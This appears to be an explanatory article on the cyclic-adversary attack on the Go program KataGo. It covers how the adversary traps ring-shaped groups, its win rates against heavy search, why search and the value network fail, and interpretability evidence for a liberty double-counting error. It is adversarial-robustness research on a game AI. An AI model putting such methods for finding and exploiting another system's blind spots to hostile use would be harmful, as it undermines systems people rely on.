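Checkpoint 39, by far the weakest of the victims, now starts to win more often. Wang and colleagues doubt that it judges these positions any better. They think it plays more defensive moves when it is far ahead, including captures of the stones in atari, and that some of these happen to save the large group. Human beginners often defend indiscriminately too, because they can't tell when a defence is needed. The adversary still wins some games against checkpoint 39, which fits this explanation, since defensive moves made without seeing the threat should sometimes fail to stop it.

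From about 270 million steps, the adversary mostly attacks rings. It does very well against Latest without search but still struggles against Latest with 4,096 visits, probably because its traps are too short. Successful attacks on the searching victim seem to need at least three moves-to-capture, and many traps at this stage have fewer, often because of leftover kos and stones in atari from the earlier method. The adversary starts to produce longer traps and win consistently against strong search only near 500 million steps.

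*Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) gives a matching timeline. The adversary took about 200 million steps to win more than 95% of games against KataGo without search, and another 300 million to beat it reliably at 4,096 visits. During the second stretch, the adversary's average losing margin against the searching victim shrank gradually before its win rate jumped.

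The sampled games don't establish why rings replaced the earlier targets. Both methods depend on KataGo misjudging the liberties of a large group. But the earlier one needs KataGo to overlook a capture on the next move, which even a short search can find. A ring can be doomed while it still has several liberties, so it allows longer traps.

The method also needs space. Wang and colleagues tested the finished adversary against Latest with 8,192 visits on every board size from 7 by 7 to 19 by 19. It built rings and won games only on boards of 12 by 12 or larger. By a rough count, a square-four group in its most compact solid form fills a block of 4 by 4 points. A solid ring around it brings the block to 6 by 6, and a solid wall around that brings it to 8 by 8, or 64 points. That is 18% of a full-sized board but 53% of an 11-by-11 board, which leaves little room for loose surrounding moves or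 for winning points elsewhere.

Lack of practice could also contribute, because only 11% of the adversary's training games were on boards smaller than 12 by 12. Still, that is about 110,000 games, more than the pass-adversary needed in total. The limit probably applies to building the ring rather than to misjudging it, because Tseng and colleagues found that a Go program using a different kind of network, a transformer, misjudges ring positions even on an 11-by-11 board.

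### The games the adversary loses

Wang and colleagues also examined ten games that the adversary lost. In all ten, the victim had built a ring, or a ring with one stone missing, and the attack failed at a later stage. The victim's network probably misjudges an incomplete ring in the same way as a complete one.

In four of the ten games, the adversary could have captured the ring immediately, or on its next turn with correct play, but gave the victim time to save it. Some of these mistakes occurred because the adversary's search modeled a victim that does not search and would keep ignoring the danger, so capturing later looked as good as capturing now. The real victim did search, and was about to defend. With A-MCTS-R, which also simulates the victim's search, the adversary found the right move in such cases. The adversary's generally weak play may also have contributed, and it may sometimes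 misjudge rings itself.

The same problem appears when the victim searches much more. The adversary lost nine of 50 games against a victim with a million visits, and Pelrine found that it had held a certain win in five of those nine. In each of the five, the victim's ring was trapped until a mistake by the adversary let it escape. The researchers then ran A-MCTS-R from the last winning position in each game, varying how much victim search it simulated. It found a winning move with ten simulated visits in two of the positions, and needed 100, 10,000 and 100,000 in the other three.

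In the other six of the ten games, the adversary never had a clear chance to capture. The victim broke through the encirclement by capturing some of the surrounding stones or by connecting the ring to another group. It may have detected the threat in some of these games, but most of the moves that saved it were also routine for a player finishing off a game with a large lead.

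## How often the attack wins, and why more search does not stop it

The cyclic-adversary won every evaluation game when Latest played without search, and 36 of 50 when Latest used ten million visits per move. The table gives the main results from Wang and colleagues. The adversary used 600 visits per move in every game.

| Victim | Visits per move | Adversary's wins | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
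| Latest, patched | 1 (no search) | 1,048 of 1,048 | 100% | 99.6–100% |
| Latest | 1 (no search) | 1,000 of 1,000 | 100% | 99.6–100% |
| Latest, patched | 4,096 | 1,007 of 1,052 | 95.7% | 94–97% |
| Latest | 4,096 | 973 of 1,000 | 97.3% | 96–98% |
| Latest | 1,000,000 | 41 of 50 | 82% | 69–91% |
| Latest | 10,000,000 | 36 of 50 | 72% | 58–84% |

The last column is a Clopper-Pearson interval, the range of true win rates that fit the result at the 95% level. KataGo loses clearly less often at a million visits than at 4,096, so more search does help. It is unclear whether ten million visits help more than one million, because two samples of 50 games could easily differ by ten percentage points by chance. But even at 58%, the bottom of the last interval, the adversary would win more games than it loses.

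(An appendix to the paper gives 76.7% for ten million visits, where the main text has 72%. The higher figure would fit 23 wins in 30 games, so it may come from an earlier and smaller sample. Either way it lies well inside the interval.)

The adversary also won all 50 of its games against a larger, 60-block KataGo network using 200 visits. That network dates from December 2022, just before KataGo's training began to include ring positions.

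When the attack works, extra search doesn't reduce the margin of defeat. *Adversarial policies in Go* lists six wins by the adversary at ten million visits, with margins from 89.5 to 167.5 points. The six listed wins against Latest without search have margins from 106.5 to 137.5 points.

### How little the extra search buys

Ten million visits is far beyond normal use. A single move takes over an hour at that setting, even on high-end consumer hardware. ELF OpenGo beat its professional opponents with 80,000 visits, less than a hundredth as many. Ten million visits is also 76 times the most that the adversary's opponents used during its training.

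To finish the games in a reasonable time, Wang and colleagues used 1,024 parallel search threads for the ten-million-visit games and ten for the million-visit games. At a fixed number of visits, more threads tend to make a program weaker. Latest was therefore probably slightly weaker than ten million visits would suggest, but the loss is unlikely to be large compared with the gain from searching 2,400 times as much as in the 4,096-visit games.

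Tseng and colleagues propose a way to judge whether a program uses its search effectively. They measure how fast its win rate against an adversary rises with extra search, which they call inference-compute robustness. They compare this with how fast its win rate rises against a copy of itself whose search stays fixed. If the win rate against the adversary rises much more slowly, the program has a weakness that extra search does not fix well.

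The adversary won 72% of its games against Latest at 10 million visits. By a rough calculation, an ordinary opponent would have won far fewer. An ordinary opponent that won 97.3% of games against Latest at 4,096 visits would be about 620 Elo points stronger. Going from 4,096 to 10 million visits takes a little over 11 doublings, and each adds about 150 points to Latest's strength if the estimated gain of 834 points between 1,600 and 80,000 visits holds at higher visit counts. The opponent would then be over 1,000 points weaker than Latest and would win about one game in 400. If each doubling added only half as much, the opponent would still win fewer than a quarter of its games.

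### Where the search goes wrong

With unlimited search, KataGo would never make a mistake, because it could follow every line of play to the end of the game and count the score. A limited search is supposed to approximate this. KataGo's developer describes the search as playing out promising moves to check whether the network's initial evaluation of them was wrong, in Go Magic's edited podcast interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*.

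But the same network evaluates the later positions, and against the cyclic-adversary most of those positions still contain the ring. If the value head rates the ring as safe now, it will usually rate it as safe four moves later too. The estimate becomes reliable only when a line in the search tree reaches the capture, because then the ring is gone and the network is evaluating an ordinary board.

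Suppose KataGo has one last chance to save the ring and is considering a move elsewhere. To discover that this move loses, the search has to follow the adversary as it fills the ring's liberties one by one. Filling one liberty of a group that looks safe seems harmless, so on each of the adversary's turns until the capture is close, the search gives most of its visits to other replies.

The effect multiplies with depth. Suppose a tenth of the visits go to the right liberty-filling move each time the adversary is to play, and KataGo's own replies don't divide the visits any further. In a trap with three moves-to-capture, the adversary moves twice, so one visit in 100 reaches the capture. With nine moves-to-capture, the adversary moves five times, so only one in 100,000 does. A search of 4,096 visits would reach the capture about 41 times in the short trap and most likely never in the long one.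 Real searches don't keep these shares fixed. They send more visits down a line that starts to look bad for KataGo, but only after they have found something bad in it.

Finding the capture once is not enough either. If the move elsewhere already has 1,000 visits when the search first reaches the capture, a few terrible results lower its average and the search turns to other moves. But under the basic rule, KataGo mostly plays the move with the most visits, so a move that saves the ring still needs about 1,000 visits. It competes for them with all the other moves that ignore the ring. In the basic form of the search, refuting one of those moves doesn't lower the estimates for the rest, so the search has to reach the capture separately for each.

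KataGo is also usually far ahead at this point, so the bonus for a larger margin can decide between moves that all seem to win. A move that gains two points elsewhere then looks better than one that protects the ring.

### Testing KataGo's judgement directly

The falling win rate doesn't by itself establish that search improves KataGo's judgement of rings. Wang and colleagues name three confounders, other effects that could produce the same fall:

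- The predictions of A-MCTS-S, the adversary's usual search, get worse as the victim searches more.
- A victim with much more search differs from the victims the adversary trained against, so the adversary meets unfamiliar play.
- More search might make KataGo build fewer rings without making it any better at judging them. Wang and colleagues compare this to a person who hates mushrooms, who is less likely to eat a poisonous one whether or not they can recognise it.

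An older version of the adversary, trained for 498 million steps against victims with at most 256 visits, won less often as the victim searched more. When it used A-MCTS-R, which also simulates the victim's search, it won all its games. So at least part of KataGo's apparent improvement in defence was due to the adversary predicting KataGo's moves poorly. This comparison covers only moderate amounts of search, because A-MCTS-R takes so much computation.

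To get around these effects, the researchers tested KataGo on individual positions from finished games. The team's Go expert chose ten games that a victim with 1,600 visits had lost to the older adversary, and found the last position in each from which the victim could still have won with best play. The expert favoured positions where the good and bad moves were clearly different, because in many others a player can postpone the decision by making a threat that the opponent must answer. The researchers then raised KataGo's search on each position in stages to 500,000 visits and recorded whether its top-ranked move was winning, losing or inconclusive.

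They ran the same test on six positions where the capture was only three moves away, counting a move by the adversary, a reply by KataGo, and the capture itself. These positions also came from games against KataGo with 1,600 visits.

| Visits | Ten last-chance positions: winning / inconclusive / losing | Six three-move traps: winning move found |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 / 0 / 10 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 2 / 1 / 7 | 0 |
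| 50,000 | 5 / 2 / 3 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 5 / 3 / 2 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 / 1 / 2 | 4 |
| 500,000 | 8 / 1 / 1 | 5 |

Here the position is fixed and the adversary makes no further moves, so the adversary's predictions and KataGo's bias toward rings can't affect the result. More search clearly helps. At 500,000 visits, KataGo found a winning move in eight of the ten last-chance positions and in five of the six short traps.

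KataGo still needed a remarkable amount of search, especially in the short traps. An amateur can read out a three-move sequence, and KataGo's play becomes superhuman at about 128 visits, yet it solved none of these six traps with 5,000. In one position, it still failed with a million visits and found the right move with 2.5 million. If there are around 200 legal moves each turn, there are about eight million possible three-move sequences, so the network's guidance in that position was not much better than trying them all.

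These samples are small and hand-picked, and the search is partly random, so the steady improvement down the table is better evidence than any single entry. In one of the ten positions, for example, KataGo ranked a winning move first at 50,000 visits but an inconclusive one at 100,000.

In the table, the victim solves eight of the ten positions with half a million visits, yet in full games it loses 82% of the time even with a million. The difference is probably in the opponent. The ten positions came from the older adversary, while the full games were against the finished one, which had trained further against victims with up to 131,072 visits and set traps that were harder to see through.

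### Longer traps against stronger search

Wang and colleagues checked this by comparing the moves-to-capture in each game across two sets of 25 randomly chosen wins. One set came from games against the victim with less search, and the other from the finished adversary's games against Latest with ten million visits.

The count needs rules because a losing player can delay the capture with threats and a winning player needn't hurry. The researchers used the fastest possible capture, but added any delaying moves that the victim had actually played. They reasoned that if KataGo rated those moves as useful, its search had probably spent computation on them. They also replaced one game with an unusually complicated fight over three kos.

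| | Less search | Ten million visits |
|---|---|---|
| Mean moves-to-capture | 6.36 | 8.36 |
| Standard deviation | 2.87 | 2.69 |
| Games with three moves-to-capture | 6 of 25 | 0 of 25 |

A t-test gives p = 0.014, so a difference this large would appear in about one pair of samples in 70 if the true means were equal. The gap of two moves is only one extra turn for each player, but in the made-up example above, each extra turn by the adversary made the capture ten times harder to reach. Wang and colleagues also found that the positions against the stronger search were more complex, with more plausible moves to consider.

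They conclude that the adversary learned to favour better-hidden traps while training against victims that searched more. Another possible reason for the gap is that the sample contains only games the adversary won. A victim with ten million visits will escape many short traps, so those traps are missing from the sample. Wang and colleagues mention this but think the effect cannot be large, because the adversary still won most of its games.

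Judging by the paper's own numbers, the selection effect could be larger than that. Dropping the six games with three-move traps from the first set leaves 19 games and raises the mean from 6.36 to 7.42, which closes about half of the gap. Those six games are 24% of the set, close to the 28% of games that the adversary lost at ten million visits. So selection might explain half the difference without any change in the adversary's play. It probably explains less, because some of the adversary's losses to strong search had nothing to do with short traps. More than half of its losses against a million visits came after it had already trapped the ring. Its training also supports adaptation, since it began to win consistently against 4,096 visits only when it began to produce longer traps.

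More search does stop some attacks. The pass-adversary, for example, mostly fails when its victim uses 16 visits. Tseng and colleagues later trained several adversaries against other networks, with the victims limited to at most 512 visits during training. Some still worked at 65,536 visits, while others had almost stopped working at 4,096. The researchers considered differences in training compute, starting network and curriculum, but no simple rule fits all the cases. For example, two adversaries started from a late checkpoint and used a coarse curriculum, but only one kept winning against strong search.

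### A billion visits

The most extreme test used five randomly chosen games in which the adversary had beaten Latest with a million visits. In each game, the researchers again found the last position from which KataGo could have won, and gave it one billion visits to choose a move. It chose a losing move in all five.

If ten million visits take over an hour per move, a billion take more than four days on the same hardware. Wang and colleagues put this at about a hundred times the search in typical computer tournaments. They conclude that more search alone is unlikely to remove the weakness without revolutionary progress in hardware.

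Five positions are too few to show how common such cases are. All five came from games that a million-visit victim had already lost, so the sample excludes easier traps. Even if a billion visits were enough for half of all such positions, five straight failures would occur about 3% of the time. The test does establish that some traps still work against a thousand times as much search as the victim had when it fell into them. One such trap is enough to lose a game, although KataGo usually misses many easier chances to save the ring first.

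### The adversary's own search

The adversary needs little search. It did best with 128 to 600 visits per move against the patched Latest playing with 4,096 visits. Going above 600 visits didn't help and may have lowered its win rate. Averaging the victim's predicted moves over rotations and reflections of the board (A-MCTS-S++) didn't help either. Each comparison is based on about 150 games, so small effects could have gone unnoticed.

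Wang and colleagues take this to mean that the strategy doesn't benefit from looking further ahead. Another factor may be that A-MCTS-S relies on a wrong model of any victim that searches. Searching longer with that model refines the adversary's moves against the modeled victim, not the real one.

That fits the five games against KataGo at a million visits in which the adversary let a trapped ring escape and A-MCTS-R later found the winning move. Every position that A-MCTS-R solved with a small simulation, it also solved with a larger one. The adversary's own search stayed at 600 visits throughout, so the improvement came from predicting KataGo's replies better.

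The repair can take fairly little computation. Simulating 100 victim visits at each step adds about 60,000 visits per move, compared with the million the victim uses, and this was enough in three of the five positions. If the adversary had gone on to win those three games, its record against a million visits would have been 44 out of 50, or 88%. Winning all five would have made it 92%, but that required simulating up to 100,000 visits at each step, which would take far more computation than the victim's own search.

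Full games gave a similar result. Wang and colleagues played a slightly earlier version of the adversary, using 128 visits per move, against a victim using 8,192. They varied how much of the victim's search the adversary simulated and ran 48 games at each setting. The adversary's win rate tended to rise with the amount of simulation, even when it simulated far less search than the victim actually did. The rise was uneven, as expected with so few games per setting. They recommend that future attacks on programs that search heavily simulate a little of the victim's search, during both training and play.

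## What the network misjudges in a ring-shaped group

KataGo's search keeps missing the danger because the network that guides it makes the same wrong estimate in position after position. Experiments have narrowed down when the estimate goes wrong and found that stones closing into a loop trigger the error. How the network arrives at the error is still conjecture. David Wu, KataGo's developer, thinks it counts the same liberties or eyes several times as information travels round the ring.

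### How sure KataGo is of winning

Wang and colleagues recorded both programs' estimates of the result at every turn. In games the victim loses, it typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game. The estimate then collapses, often one move before the adversary captures the ring.

The researchers measured the error over a whole game with binary cross-entropy, the same kind of loss that trains the value head. For one prediction it is −ln p, where p is the probability the program assigned to the actual result. A 50% prediction scores 0.69. A 99% prediction scores 0.01 when it is right and 4.6 when it is wrong, and a wrong 99.9% prediction scores 6.9.

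They averaged this loss over many games played by Latest with 4,096 visits. In games that the adversary won, the loss stayed above the level of KataGo's ordinary self-play games for most of the game, and came close to that level only about 40 to 50 moves from the end. This can still fit a collapse one move before the capture, because the players usually fill in the rest of the board after the capture, which therefore probably comes a few dozen moves before the end.

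Examining only the games a program lost makes its predictions of winning look overconfident, but the effect is small here because the adversary won about 97% of its games against Latest with this much search.

A forecast can be reasonable for the position and still turn out wrong, though. The value head learned from games in which KataGo played both sides, so it estimates who would win if KataGo took over for both players. For much of the game, Latest really is far ahead. In the game that Kellin Pelrine annotated, a high estimate was reasonable until move 189, Black's last chance to save the ring, and wrong after it. Among the estimates, those between that last chance and the capture are therefore the clearest evidence that the network misjudges the ring. Before that, the error shows mainly in KataGo's moves, which leave the ring undefended.

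In some games the estimate swings wildly before it settles on a loss. In one randomly chosen game it jumped several times between moves 248 and 272, during a ko fight, perhaps because each capture in the ko changed which stones were in atari. The adversary's estimates change much more slowly and are less confident. Tseng and colleagues put its network at about a million parameters, roughly 2% of the size of Latest's. But the small network has an easier task, because it has to predict results against one opponent that it nearly always beats, and it could do that fairly well without evaluating rings correctly.

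### Breaking the ring

A ring cut at one point is still a single group, because its stones remain connected through the rest of the ring. An experimenter can therefore remove the loop and change almost nothing else. Wang and colleagues prepared three pairs of positions differing in this way, and a fourth pair as a control.

| Where the position comes from | Difference between the two boards | State of the group |
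|---|---|---|
| Built by hand, with few possible moves | two adjacent stones change colour, which breaks the ring | dead |
| A game between a human and KataGo | one stone changes colour, which breaks the ring | dead |
| Adapted from a game between the adversary and KataGo | one stone moves by one point, which leaves the ring incomplete | alive |
| The same game, with the ring already broken (control) | the latest move goes to a different point, which changes nothing important | no ring on either board |

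In each of the first three pairs, the change doesn't affect the liberty counts, the best moves, or which groups are alive or dead. The score also stays the same, except in the human's game, where it may shift by one point. A player who understood the position would judge both boards alike. Yet without search, many KataGo networks evaluate the two versions of the hand-built position very differently, and they do the same with the position from the human's game. Wang and colleagues call the difference dramatic but give no win probabilities, and they don't say whether the evaluation also changes in the third pair, where the ring is alive.

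Two pairs alone could mislead, since recolouring a stone also changes the local pattern around it. Wu tried similar edits on many more positions. He reported the results on the forum LessWrong, under the username polytope, in the discussion of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. His illustration has three cases, each with one group surrounded by another. The surrounding group links back to itself only in the first case, which is also the only one KataGo misjudges.

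Wu opened the loop without letting the inside group out by using a crosscut, a block of four points where each player holds two diagonally opposite stones. Neither player's stones connect there, so the ring is broken but the inside group still can't escape. He also found no difference between rings with most of their liberties on the outside and rings that shared most of them with the inside group.

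Wu's tests are informal, since he published no counts, but they do cover the obvious alternative explanations. If KataGo couldn't judge large groups, or groups that surround other groups, it should also fail when the loop is open. Writing as lightvector in the Go forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, Wu added that big capturing races and kos can also be hard for programs, but that neither is the cause here.

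The network also seems to misjudge rings that are one stone short, as the ring was at move 189 of Pelrine's annotated game. These rings may differ from broken ones because the gap is still open. If the ring's owner can fill it at any time, the network could reasonably treat the stones on either side as connected, whereas an enemy stone there breaks the connection for good.

### What changes inside the network

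Wang and colleagues also used the paired positions to look for the error inside the network. Each layer of Latest has 256 channels and produces 92,416 numbers, called activations, for a single position. They numbered the layers they examined from 1 to 41, starting with the input layer and followed by one layer for each of the 40 blocks.

The researchers first compared nine versions of KataGo's network on the ring position from the human's game. These were Latest, four earlier versions and four later ones, at roughly equal intervals of training. The last two came after KataGo's training began to include ring positions. For each layer, the researchers measured how much each version's activations differed from those of Latest.

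The two versions trained on rings differed from Latest far more than the other six did. The versions are evenly spaced, so ordinary training over a similar period doesn't explain this. The difference was concentrated in the later layers. All nine versions were much alike up to about layer 11, after which the newest gradually diverged, clearly by layer 16 and strongly from layers 21 and 22. When the researchers averaged the activations within each channel, both ring-trained versions separated from the rest after layer 21.

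In layer 26, two or three channels stood out because their activations differed between Latest and the newest version over the entire board. The only earlier layers with anything comparable were a few where the overall differences were tiny. Wang and colleagues then compared different positions using only Latest. The same channels differed between the intact ring and the broken one, both in the human's game and in the hand-built position. In these channels, training on rings had changed the network's response to an intact ring in much the same way as breaking the ring did.

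The other two pairs support a link with the loop. When the ring was alive, the channels still differed, but less, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the group being safe whether or not the network makes its error. In the control pair, which had no ring on either board, the channels showed nothing unusual.

These results locate an effect of the error but perhaps not its source. Wang and colleagues point out that the versions already differ several layers before layer 26, so the channels may only pass on an earlier mistake. The channels might also carry the network's estimate of who is winning rather than respond to rings as such. Breaking the ring sharply changes that estimate, at least in the two positions with a dead group, so any channel carrying it would change too. This reading would fit the researchers' observations that the difference covers the whole board and that the sign of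 the activations depends on whose turn it is.

The pair with the living ring is the best evidence against this alternative, because the same player is winning on both boards and the channels still differ. The evidence would be stronger if Wang and colleagues had reported that KataGo's evaluation stayed the same. A more direct test would alter these channels while the network runs and check whether its judgement of the ring improves. Wang and colleagues suggest intervening on the channels but did not try it.

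### Wu's explanation: counting round the loop

Wu's proposal starts from the fact that each three-by-three layer of a convolutional network moves information by one point. Information about a liberty at one end of a group has to travel step by step to the other end, and each layer learns its step separately. In the discussion on LessWrong, Wu compares this to a game of telephone.

A network that works this way could count liberties by passing subtotals along the stones. A stone that receives a count of three from its east neighbour and has one liberty of its own would pass four to its west neighbour. It would also add its own liberty to the count from the west and pass that total east. If the group is a line or branches like a tree, every subtotal starts at an end and the network counts each liberty once.

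Because a ring has no ends, a subtotal of liberties that goes all the way round comes back to where it started. The subtotal has no record of which liberties it already includes, so the next lap adds them again. The network would then judge the ring to have far more liberties than it does, and therefore to be safe.

The following toy model makes the arithmetic concrete. It is not a description of KataGo's actual computation. Number the stones of a group in order, and let ℓ(i) be the number of liberties next to stone i, with no liberty touching two stones. R(i, t) is the count that has reached stone i from the left after t steps, and L(i, t) the count from the right. Both start at zero, and at each step

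R(i, t + 1) = ℓ(i − 1) + R(i − 1, t)

L(i, t + 1) = ℓ(i + 1) + L(i + 1, t)

The estimate at stone i is ℓ(i) + R(i, t) + L(i, t). Each count keeps moving in the same direction, so a liberty cannot be passed back and forth between two neighbours. A stone at the end of a line receives nothing from the side where it has no neighbour.

The table compares a line of 12 stones with a ring of 12 stones around a square of four points. The opponent has filled all but four liberties of each group, and those four are spaced evenly along it. The table gives the estimate at a stone near the middle of the line and at a stone on the ring, neither of which has a liberty of its own.

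| Steps | Line of 12 stones | Ring of 12 stones |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 12 | 4 | 8 |
| 24 | 4 | 16 |

The count for the line settles at the correct answer. The count for the ring reaches the correct answer after six steps, when the two streams of counts have each covered half the loop, and then grows past it without limit. Stopping at six steps would fix this ring, but a ring of 30 stones would need about 15 steps and a long line would need even more, so no single stopping point works for every group. Latest has about 80 three-by-three layers, enough for the counts to travel around most rings several times.

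KataGo has no trouble with the smallest rings, such as the stones around a one-point eye, although the toy model, taken literally, implies that it should exaggerate their liberties the most. In a fixed number of steps, the counts complete more laps of a small ring than of a large one. Wu's explanation is that a few layers can take in a shape that small all at once. Such rings are also extremely common, and the network has to recognise them anyway to count eyes. For larger rings, nobody has published a test of how the error depends on length, although this would be a natural way to check the theory.

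### A simpler rule that is nearly always right

One reader of the LessWrong post found it striking that KataGo could play superhuman Go with a flawed version of so basic a concept as liberties. Wu replied by comparing two rules that the network could have learned:

1. Collect all the empty points next to the group into a set, and count the members of the set.
2. Start at a stone and count the empty points next to it. Add the same count for each neighbouring stone of the group, and so on outward, never stepping straight back. Subtract something wherever the group touches one empty point from several sides.

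The subtraction in the second rule is a small local correction for liberties counted twice at bends. For example, a group on D4, E4 and E5 has seven liberties, but adding up the empty points next to each stone gives eight, because D5 touches both D4 and E5.

The first rule is mathematically neater, but the second is easier to compute because it needs no record of the points already counted. Programmers make the same mistake when they write code to explore a network of connections and forget to mark the places it has visited. Such code works as long as the network has no loops. Adding a record of counted points to the second rule would turn it into the first, but this would take extra memory, which a neural network would have to learn to use.

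KataGo's training put little pressure on it to learn the harder rule. Wu estimates that large rings whose safety is in real doubt occur naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games. That would be fewer than 57,000 of the roughly 57 million games used to train Latest. He says a notable case comes up in professional tournaments only every few years and tends to make the Go news.

KataGo may have learned little even from the rings that did occur in self-play, because the same network plays both sides. If the network rates a doomed ring as safe, the attacking side has no reason to fill the ring's liberties. The ring then survives, and the result of the game appears to confirm the estimate.

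### How well the explanation holds up

Wu was more than 70% confident that this is broadly what happens, even if some details are wrong. He said he had no direct evidence of the counting itself. His evidence was the effect of breaking the loop and the network's response to new data. Within two months after KataGo's training run began including ring positions, the network's estimates for many of them had shifted dramatically. This supports the claim that such positions used to be too rare, but a network with some other faulty rule would probably have improved too.

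*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* objects that double counting can't fully explain the failure, because KataGo solves simpler life-and-death problems in which a group has inside liberties. Wu replied that this supports his explanation, because KataGo handles inside liberties when there is no large loop and fails when there is one, so the loop must be what matters.

His reply answers the objection but doesn't show that counting is the mechanism. The network might, for instance, have learned that an area enclosed by one unbroken group normally belongs to that group and can provide it with eyes. That rule would also fail when the enclosed stones were about to help capture the ring, and it would no longer apply once the loop was broken. If the network counts liberties repeatedly, it should rate a ring with six liberties as much safer than a ring with three, whereas the number should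 matter less if it mainly responds to the enclosure. The published comparisons keep the number of liberties constant, so they can't be used to distinguish between these explanations.

Tseng and colleagues cite the same LessWrong comment and summarise Wu's idea as a local algorithm for deciding whether a group is alive, which fails to generalise to larger groups. This shifts the emphasis a little towards size, whereas Wu's test cases include large groups that KataGo judges correctly as long as they don't close into a loop.

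Tseng and colleagues found the same weakness in a network built on a transformer, in which information can pass directly between distant parts of the board. This seems to weaken the part of the explanation based on convolution. Wu had said beforehand that he had no idea whether a transformer would do better. The result does less to weaken his comparison of the two rules, since keeping track of what has been counted could be extra work for either kind of network.

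### Eyes that only look false

In the forum thread, Wu says the network miscounts eyes as well as liberties. It in effect adds up those it finds along the group in every direction, and rates the group as alive if the total comes to two eyes or to more liberties than the neighbouring groups have. A ring has no end where the count would stop, so the network can count the same eyes and liberties more than once.

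Counting an eye twice is a worse mistake than counting a liberty twice, because it makes a group that can be captured appear impossible to capture. Counting a ring's eight liberties as sixteen matters only if the ring is in a capturing race.

Rings also make eyes difficult for reasons unrelated to neural networks. A false eye is an empty point with stones of one colour on all four sides that belong to separate groups. The opponent can put one of these groups in atari, and its owner then has to fill the eye to save the group. Players learn to tell real eyes from false ones with a quick local test. Away from the edge, an eye is usually false if the opponent holds two of the four diagonal points around it.

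The diagonal test for false eyes can fail on a ring. Suppose Black has two curved groups, an upper and a lower, that form a loop except for an empty point on the left and another on the right. Each empty point borders both groups. White holds two of the points diagonal to each, so both eyes look false.

If only the left-hand eye existed, White could fill all the other liberties of the lower group. Black would then have to fill the eye to connect the two groups, or lose the lower one. With both eyes, White cannot force this choice. A white stone in either eye has no liberties and captures nothing, because each black group still has the other eye as a liberty. Both groups are permanently safe, and Go players call the shape a two-headed dragon.

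Nothing near either eye shows that the eye is real. To find out, a player or program has to follow the stones all the way round the ring and check that the second eye is different from the first. A program that counted eyes without this check would correctly rate the two-headed dragon as alive, but it would also rate a ring with a single eye as alive because it would count that eye twice.

According to Wu, the faulty count survived training partly because many naturally occurring rings really are alive. Eyes that would be false elsewhere can work in a ring, and the network judges those groups correctly for the wrong reason. When he chose ring positions for KataGo's later training, he spent several hours adding contrasting examples by hand, in which the same group had different numbers of liberties or of eyes that only looked false.

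### The liberty counts KataGo already receives

KataGo's input maps already mark the groups with one, two or three liberties. Ordinary code works these out before the network runs, and it counts correctly even when a group forms a loop, so it may seem odd that KataGo could miscount liberties.

The maps only show liberty counts up to three, however, so a ring with four liberties looks the same as one with twenty. The network has to work out larger counts itself, and races between large groups often depend on them. In the made-up race described earlier, Black had already lost when it was Black's turn and the ring had four liberties, because the inside group had five. The input would not have marked the ring as short of liberties until it was too late to save it.

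That explains why the maps give no early warning, but not why KataGo often remains confident when the ring is down to three or two liberties, which the maps do show. The version of Wu's theory that involves eyes explains this better than the one that involves only liberties. A group with two eyes can be safe with just two liberties, so the network must have learned to discount low liberty counts when it detects two eyes. If it counts one eye twice, it will treat the ring as safe even though the maps correctly show that it has few liberties.

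Two eyes always provide at least two liberties, so a ring with only one liberty left cannot have two eyes. The adversary then captures it on its next move unless KataGo can add a liberty. KataGo's estimate typically drops sharply at this point. The timing fits the theory, but it would also fit any other theory in which the network wrongly evaluates the ring as having two eyes.

### Weaknesses that programmers already knew

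The liberty maps exist because earlier Go programs had similar problems. Wang and colleagues list several known weaknesses, largely from discussions with Wu.

Ladders are the best-known example of a tactic that neural networks often misread, especially early in training and sometimes even with thousands of visits per move. The chase can run for dozens of moves, and its outcome depends on stones at the far side of the board, but beginners learn to read ladders in their first weeks. KataGo solves the problem by including a ladder map in the network's input.

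Programs also occasionally missed captures that they or their opponent could make on the next move. The known cases involved very large groups in slightly unusual situations, where an intermediate player would easily have seen the capture. The liberty maps reduce these mistakes in KataGo.

Some openings are so complicated that programs miss the one unusual move they need. The best-known example is the Flying Dagger, a corner sequence named after the professional Mi Yuting. Wu dealt with it by adding a large collection of variations to KataGo's training. According to Tseng and colleagues, KataGo starts 14% of its self-play games from specially chosen positions that ordinary self-play would rarely reach.

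A hand-built position that helped inspire the search for an adversary had also exposed a different kind of error. In this position, Black has a row of separate groups beside a large white group, and wins by connecting them all and capturing the white group. Black can do this with a simple method, connecting two groups at once if White plays between them and otherwise connecting any two. KataGo, playing both sides, lost as Black in 40% of games. Wang and colleagues think this is because Black has to answer correctly throughout a long series of moves, and one mistake loses the game.

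Rings were also on the list. In the forum thread, Wu writes that he had tested two other programs' networks on rings a couple of years earlier, and that both had great trouble with them. He also writes that two-headed dragons were already a recognised source of errors. But nobody had found a way to make rings appear regularly, and they seemed too rare to matter much. Wang and colleagues did not know of the weakness until their adversary found it.

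Wang and colleagues think rings differ from the older problems by combining three features. The error persists even with a very large search, it regularly decides the game, and the attacker doesn't need to follow an exact sequence of moves. Ladders and the Flying Dagger also had remedies that a programmer could specify once the problem was known. KataGo's developers could in principle add another input map with the true liberty count of every large group, but it would fix only the ring weakness.

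### How much of the computation is known

No published work found so far has traced how KataGo's network gets from the stones of a ring to its estimate that the ring is safe. The layer-26 experiments come closest. In the LessWrong discussion, the researcher Haoxing Du mentioned having studied the inside of Leela Zero, another Go program, but not this attack. Du said that a group in a related training programme had examined a liberty-counting problem but "they didn't get very far". Du still thought that a rough explanation of the ring error would probably not be hard to find.

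*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) uses KataGo's predictions of who will own each point to map how strongly the groups on a board affect one another. It doesn't examine how the network produces those predictions.

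## Amateurs who beat the adversary, and people and programs it reaches

The cyclic-adversary is a poor Go player. Tony Wang, the paper's first author and a novice at the game, won both his games against it, by 65.5 points as White and by 36.5 as Black. But the weakness it exploits is also present in other Go programs, and strong human players can exploit it too. Against at least one of those programs, a human did so far more reliably than the adversary.

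### How weak the adversary is

In the games listed in *Human games*, Wang played the finished version of the adversary with its usual 600 visits per move. Wang also beat the earlier pass-adversary, by 314.5 and 253.5 points. In the 314.5-point win, the pass-adversary could have held at most 26 of the board's 361 points.

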